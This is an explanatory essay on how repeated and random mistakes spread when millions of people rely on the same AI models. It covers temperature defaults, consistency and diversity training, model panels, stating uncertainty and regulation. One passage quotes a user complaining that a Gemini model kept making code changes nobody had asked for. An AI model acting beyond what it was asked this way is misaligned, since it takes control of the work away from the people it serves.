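Suppose two mistakes each mislead about 1,000 people. In the first, 1,000 people ask a question and all get the same wrong answer. In the second, a million people ask a question and each has a 0.1% chance of getting a wrong answer.

| | Repeated mistake | Random mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing: chance that a misled person who asks again gets a different answer | 0% | at least 99.9% |
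| Repair: tries needed for a 95% chance of reproducing the mistake | 1 | about 3,000 |
| Exploitation: share of askers who get a wrong answer that an attacker has prepared for | 100% | at most 0.1% |

The random mistake is easier for a misled person to notice and harder to exploit, while the repeated one is easier to reproduce and repair. But an attacker could still reach all 1,000 people misled by the random mistake if their wrong answers were the same. The company can repair the repeated mistake quickly only after someone who knows the right answer, or checks it elsewhere, reports it.

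## How should providers set randomness and supply variety?

The companies that run AI models now decide how much chance goes into an answer, a choice they recently took away from the programmers who build on those models. In a 2025 copy of its documentation, Anthropic set the default temperature, which controls randomness, at 1.0 and advised programmers to use a value closer to 0 for analytical tasks and closer to 1 for creative ones. A programmer could choose more consistent answers for a tax calculator and more varied ones for a story generator.

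This is no longer possible on many newer models. The table draws on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5 and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

| Model | What happens to a programmer's temperature setting |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Programmers have to remove it |
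| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Programmers have to remove it unless they switch reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Programmers should omit it, and some values cause an error |
| Claude Opus 5 | Any value except the default causes an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The service ignores it |

When providers fix the temperature and the value is public, it is usually 1. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* says that programmers who use that model through Amazon must set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepted only the default of 1.

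The change is easiest to miss at Google, which deprecated temperature and two related settings on 21 July 2026. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach points out in a blog post that an old request can remain valid even though the program has lost a control it relied on. A company that had set the temperature to 0 for its medical answers could now be giving patients randomly sampled answers without knowing it.

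One possible reason for the change is that low temperatures can harm reasoning. According to a user quoted in *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, Google gave this reason in AI Studio, its site for trying out models, when it advised people to keep Gemini 3 at 1.0. The user disagreed, complaining that at 1.0 the model kept making code changes nobody had asked for. But the advice fits Orly and colleagues' finding that greedy decoding can keep a model on a wrong path even when the question is easy.

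Programmers never had a guarantee of repeatable outputs. Anthropic says that a temperature of 0 never ensured identical outputs on its earlier models. In a 2025 copy of its documentation, Google Cloud promised only a "best effort" to repeat an answer when the programmer fixed the seed.

The main setting left is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Anthropic's default is high for Fable 5.2 and medium for Opus 5.5, while OpenAI's is medium for GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra. In Suzuki's test of medical-device documents, less reasoning usually made a model's verdicts vary more from run to run, so effort now partly controls randomness, as temperature used to. It is an imperfect substitute for temperature because more reasoning costs more and, Althoubi found, makes wrong answers more alike.

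### Making answers more alike

Programmers who run an open-weight model themselves can still lower the temperature. In the kitchen example, greedy decoding gave fewer wrong answers than sampling, but it repeated each wrong answer to everyone. Even with greedy decoding, two people who word a question differently can get different answers.

Training can target this difference directly. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a small Llama model on real questions about jobs and investments. Each question came in two versions that differed only in whether the person was male or female. In this kind of training, the software generates several answers to a group of matching prompts, scores them, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The score was

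$$R = \alpha H + \beta F, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the symbols in an answer, which the researchers use as a measure of how informative it is. $F$ is higher when the answers to the two versions have similar entropy. The table shows the average entropy before and after training. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.

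| | Male version | Female version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, before | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.07 |
| Jobs, after | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investments, before | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.16 |
| Investments, after | 4.45 | 4.48 | 0.72 |

Prabhune and colleagues conclude that the training made the model more consistent. Both gaps shrank, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level before training. The results for single questions are no stronger. Chance alone would produce two or three significant gaps among 51 questions, and there were 3 before training and 2 after. Those 2 were on questions that had shown no significant gap before.

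The measure also doesn't detect whether two people got the same advice. "The rice is safe, not risky" and "The rice is risky, not safe" contain the same words and letters, so they have the same entropy. A model that gave the first answer to men and the second to women would get a perfect score on $F$.

Even a method that worked perfectly would move every wording to the model's average probabilities, whether or not they favor the right answer. In the earlier example, half the people word the rice question so that the wrong "yes" has a probability of 0.95, and the other half so that it has 0.45. If training moved both to the average of 0.70, greedy decoding would mislead a million people instead of 500,000. If the two probabilities had been 0.55 and 0.05, the same training would have cut the number from 500,000 to zero. A provider therefore needs to know whether the average favors the right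 answer before it adopts the result of consistency training. Rewarding correct answers to every wording avoids the problem, but only for questions whose answers the provider can check.

### Making answers more varied

Training can also reward a model for varied answers. Tianjian Li and colleagues published one such method, DARLING, in 2025. It draws several answers to a prompt, uses a classifier to find which ones mean the same thing, and multiplies each answer's quality score by a score for how much it differs from the rest.

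Suppose a model writes eight equally good metaphors for time, seven about a river and one about a weaver. If each metaphor's diversity score is the share of the other seven that differ from it in meaning, each river metaphor scores 1/7 and the weaver metaphor scores 1. The weaver metaphor's reward is seven times as large, so the model learns to produce it more often.

Multiplying the scores protects accuracy as long as the quality score is reliable. If seven answers correctly call the rice unsafe and one calls it safe, a quality score of zero cancels the odd answer's reward for being different. But if the grader misses the mistake and rates all eight equally, the wrong answer gets the largest reward because it differs most. In Li and colleagues' tests, DARLING produced better and more novel writing than training for quality alone. It also raised success on competition mathematics, where software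 can check the answers.

Programmers can get some of the same effect without training. In 2025, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers together with their probabilities. For example, instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the prompt asks for five, each with a probability. On creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. This fits the finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that changes to the prompt reliably increase variety.

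A list gives each person more choice, but people's results will differ only if they don't all take the first item. The software can choose for them by drawing from the list at random, which worked well in tests by Ballestero and colleagues. On factual questions, drawing from a list gives some people a less likely answer, as ordinary sampling does. The probabilities a model writes down can also be wrong.

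A provider could also send different users to different models. Suppose it has two models that each give fixed answers to yes-or-no questions. The better one is wrong on 5% of questions, the other is wrong on 8%, and both are wrong on the same 2% (these numbers are invented). The provider could use only the better model, assign half its users to each model, or run both and show the better model's answer, with a warning when the two disagree.

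| Policy | Wrong answers per million | Questions on which everyone is wrong and gets no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Better model for everyone | 50,000 | 5% |
| Half the users on each model | 65,000 | 2% |
| Better model, with a warning when the other disagrees | 50,000 | 2% |

Splitting the users makes universal mistakes less common but adds 15,000 wrong answers per million. The panel makes universal mistakes that come without a warning equally rare, and it adds no wrong answers. But it has to run two models for every question, and it shows warnings on 9% of questions, even though the better model was right on two thirds of those.

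Outvoting the best model lowered accuracy in the test on Colombian law, so a panel is more useful for finding doubtful answers than for overruling that model. The gain also depends on choosing models that fail on different questions, which some providers' tools make difficult. One Anthropic tool lets a model ask another for advice while it works, but the adviser must be at least as capable as the model it advises. Fable 5.2 can therefore ask only Mythos 5.2, a restricted-access model with the same capabilities, or another Fable 5.2. Anthropic also observed that Fable 5.2, at high effort in a coding product, started helper agents to review its own work. Such reviews can catch careless slips, but the reviewer is likely to share the model's blind spots.

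Providers are also reducing the variety that comes from different versions. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending all programmers' requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and those for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. The newer models may well be better, but products still using an older version all began making the newer one's mistakes at the same time.

### One answer that shows the uncertainty

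Instead of choosing between a repeated answer and a random one, a provider can give everyone the same answer and include the doubt in it. In the rice example, the model gives the wrong "yes" a probability of 0.70. Suppose the answer told everyone there was a 30% chance that the rice was unsafe. If falling ill costs a person $L$ and throwing away good rice costs $W$, they should throw it away when

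$$0.3\,L > 0.7\,W$$

which is true whenever illness is more than 2.3 times as bad as wasting the rice. Nearly everyone would throw it away. The model's favourite answer is still wrong, but the stated doubt leads people to the right action. Where people's situations do differ, they can act differently for good reasons, such as a weak immune system, instead of because of a random number.

Providers can estimate the model's uncertainty by sampling several answers, as semantic entropy does, or by asking the model to state it. Both methods fail when the model is confidently wrong in every answer. If the model had given "safe" a probability of 0.99, a person would have to consider illness 99 times as bad as wasted rice before throwing it away, and everyone would get the same false reassurance. Because training often leaves assistants overconfident, a provider should check the stated probabilities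 against real results before showing them to people.

Warnings also stop working if every answer has one. By the odds formula for agreement, a signal that is equally likely with right and wrong answers doesn't change the odds that an answer is right. A model that adds "consult a professional" to all its medical answers doesn't help readers decide which ones to doubt.

Longer answers also take more time to read. Twenty extra seconds for each of a million people adds up to more than 5,500 hours, and people in a hurry may read only the first line. Anthropic says that Opus 5 already writes longer answers than earlier Opus models and tells programmers to ask explicitly for shorter ones. Some instructions could remove useful caveats as well as padding. OpenAI suggests a prompt to stop GPT-6 Astra from pausing too often during tasks, and part of it tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings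 or disclaimers about hypothetical risks. If a programmer copied that into a product for health advice, it might also suppress the sentence about the 30%.

On disputed subjects, an answer can set out the competing views, but this can create false balance. If 95 of 100 relevant experts hold one view and five hold another, two paragraphs of equal length suggest an even split. Giving the proportions helps where someone has measured them. Users also all get the same selection of views, so a view the model leaves out is missing for everyone. Wright and colleagues found that chatbots' claims covered a narrower range than search results, so even answers that look balanced risk leaving views out.

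Governments have also begun to ask for models that express doubt. A US executive order of July 2025 requires language models bought by federal agencies to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

### Treating a reply as a policy

In the documents that describe how their models should behave, some developers discuss the effect of giving many people the same answer. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic lists correlation as one way Claude differs from a human professional. Every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), so the copies' choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

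Anthropic also asks Claude to think of a reply as a policy. Because Claude usually can't check who is writing, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same setting and choose the response that is best overall. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would let them do little damage.

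Written as a formula, this means choosing the reply $a$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i n_i\,L_i(a)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of senders of type $i$ and $L_i(a)$ is the harm the reply does to them or through them. For a fixed group of senders whose outcomes don't affect each other, a random mix of replies again can't beat the best single one. The exercise therefore favours a reply that works for the whole group, such as one that names both tax forms and explains who needs which. It can't correct a mistaken belief, because the model uses the same belief to estimate the harm to every sender.

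In the constitution, Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of making the world's views more uniform and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on heated political issues. Anthropic adds that this reticence doesn't excuse false balance.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, also asks for significant viewpoints to be described fairly, without too much weight on minor ones. It ranks outcomes under uncertainty from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't determine when to hedge, but giving each outcome a value does. Suppose the two right answers are worth 1 and 0.8, no answer is worth 0, and the two wrong ones are worth −0.5 and −1.5. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a confident answer is worth $2.5p - 1.5$ on average and a hedged one $1.3p - 0.5$. The confident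 answer is better only when $p$ is above about 0.83, so a model that was 70% sure should hedge. If a confident mistake were worse, as it is with medicines, the threshold would be higher.

### A dose, an opinion, a story and a tip

The best policy depends on whether a request has one right answer and whether people's choices affect each other. Four requests show how much the best policy can vary, although many new models use the same fixed temperature for all of them.

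People who ask for the dose of a common drug should get the same answer if their relevant details are the same. Randomness has no benefit here, and if one answer in 1,000 put the decimal point one place off, 1,000 people in a million would read a dose ten times too high or too low. Prabhune and colleagues distinguish this unwanted variation from differences justified by medical facts such as age, other illnesses or pregnancy. The assistant should therefore ask for any of these facts that are missing, then take the dose from an official label instead of generating it from memory. If the label is wrong or out of date, everyone gets the mistake, but correcting the label once fixes it for everyone.

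On a contested political question, such as whether to raise a tax, it is better to give everyone the same account of the main positions and the evidence for each than to let sampling pick a side for each person. Suppose a one-sided answer changes the minds of 2% of its readers. If a million people all read the same side, 20,000 move in one direction. If the model takes each side half the time, about 10,000 move each way and the totals hardly change, but a random draw still decides which argument each person sees. If it takes one side 90% of the time, about 18,000 move one way and 2,000 the other. If part of the question is factual, such as how much money the tax would raise, the answer should give the best estimate and its uncertainty rather than treat the figure as a matter of opinion.

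A request for a story idea has no wrong answer in the same sense, so variety does little harm as long as the ideas are good. In the study of metaphors for time, 85.1% of the single-metaphor answers used a river, so two answers drawn at random would both use a river 72% of the time. If the model chose evenly among ten good metaphors, two people would get the same one 10% of the time. Providers could reward diversity in training or have the model draw from a long list. The assistant could also ask for the person's own idea first and then help develop it, since experiments by Dong and Yakura and by Li, Hu and colleagues found more variety when people supplied the starting point.

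Routes and investment tips are different because when people follow the advice, they change the traffic or prices it describes. For a route, the best source is a navigation service that counts the cars.

Suppose a million people ask a model for one promising small company to invest in, and 1% of them each put $5,000 into the company it names. That is $50 million, or ten days' trading if $5 million of the shares normally trade each day. The price would jump, and later buyers would pay more. If the model instead picked at random from 100 such companies, each would get about $500,000, but every person would still own a single risky stock. Telling everyone to spread their money across many companies solves both problems, and the advice can be the same for everyone. But if the model told a million people on the same morning to get out of the market, their different holdings would offer little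 protection.

### Who pays for variety?

A provider has little reason to supply variety that mainly helps people other than the user asking. In the example with two models, splitting the users raises the provider's error rate from 5% to 6.5%. Customers who compare products would notice the increase, while the benefit of having fewer questions that everyone gets wrong is spread across society. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment faced a similar conflict. A provider does have a reason to offer variety when its own users want it, as with ideas for stories or gifts.

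Rival companies train different models, so competition creates some variety without anyone planning it, though the measurements of shared errors suggest less than you would expect from the number of brands. Large buyers could add more. A hospital group or a government department that answers questions for millions of people could pay for a second model from another developer and look into the cases where the two disagree. It would get much of the benefit itself, because a shared mistake would affect its own patients or citizens.

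Anyone who runs an open-weight model can set the temperature, fix the seed and keep an old version after the big providers have moved on to newer ones. Public money can support such models too. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with documented training data and a large share of text in languages other than English. Different data could lead to different mistakes, but a weaker model also makes more mistakes, so it may be more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement.

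Financial regulators have paid particular attention to the danger of shared models. In 2023, Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that AI could make markets more fragile if many firms acted on the same signal from one base model or data source. In November 2024, a report by the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, listed correlated markets and dependence on a few suppliers among the risks of AI. It mainly called for better information and stronger supervision, which would help authorities detect a monoculture but wouldn't make firms' models more varied.

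Competition law can widen people's choice of product. Where the EU has designated a large company's service, its Digital Markets Act provides for screens where people choose a default search engine, browser or virtual assistant. Such a screen would do little to protect against shared mistakes if the assistants on it failed on the same questions. Neither users nor the regulator could tell from the list of names whether they did.

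A regulator could give all the large assistants the same questions and publish how often they fail together, along with each one's own error rate. Toups and colleagues have done this kind of analysis with commercial systems for recognising speech, faces and the tone of texts. For assistants, the test would have to use the products the public uses, with their default settings, and ask each question several times. It would also need new questions regularly, because providers could otherwise train their models on the old ones, which could remove the shared mistakes from the test results but leave them in the advice people get.
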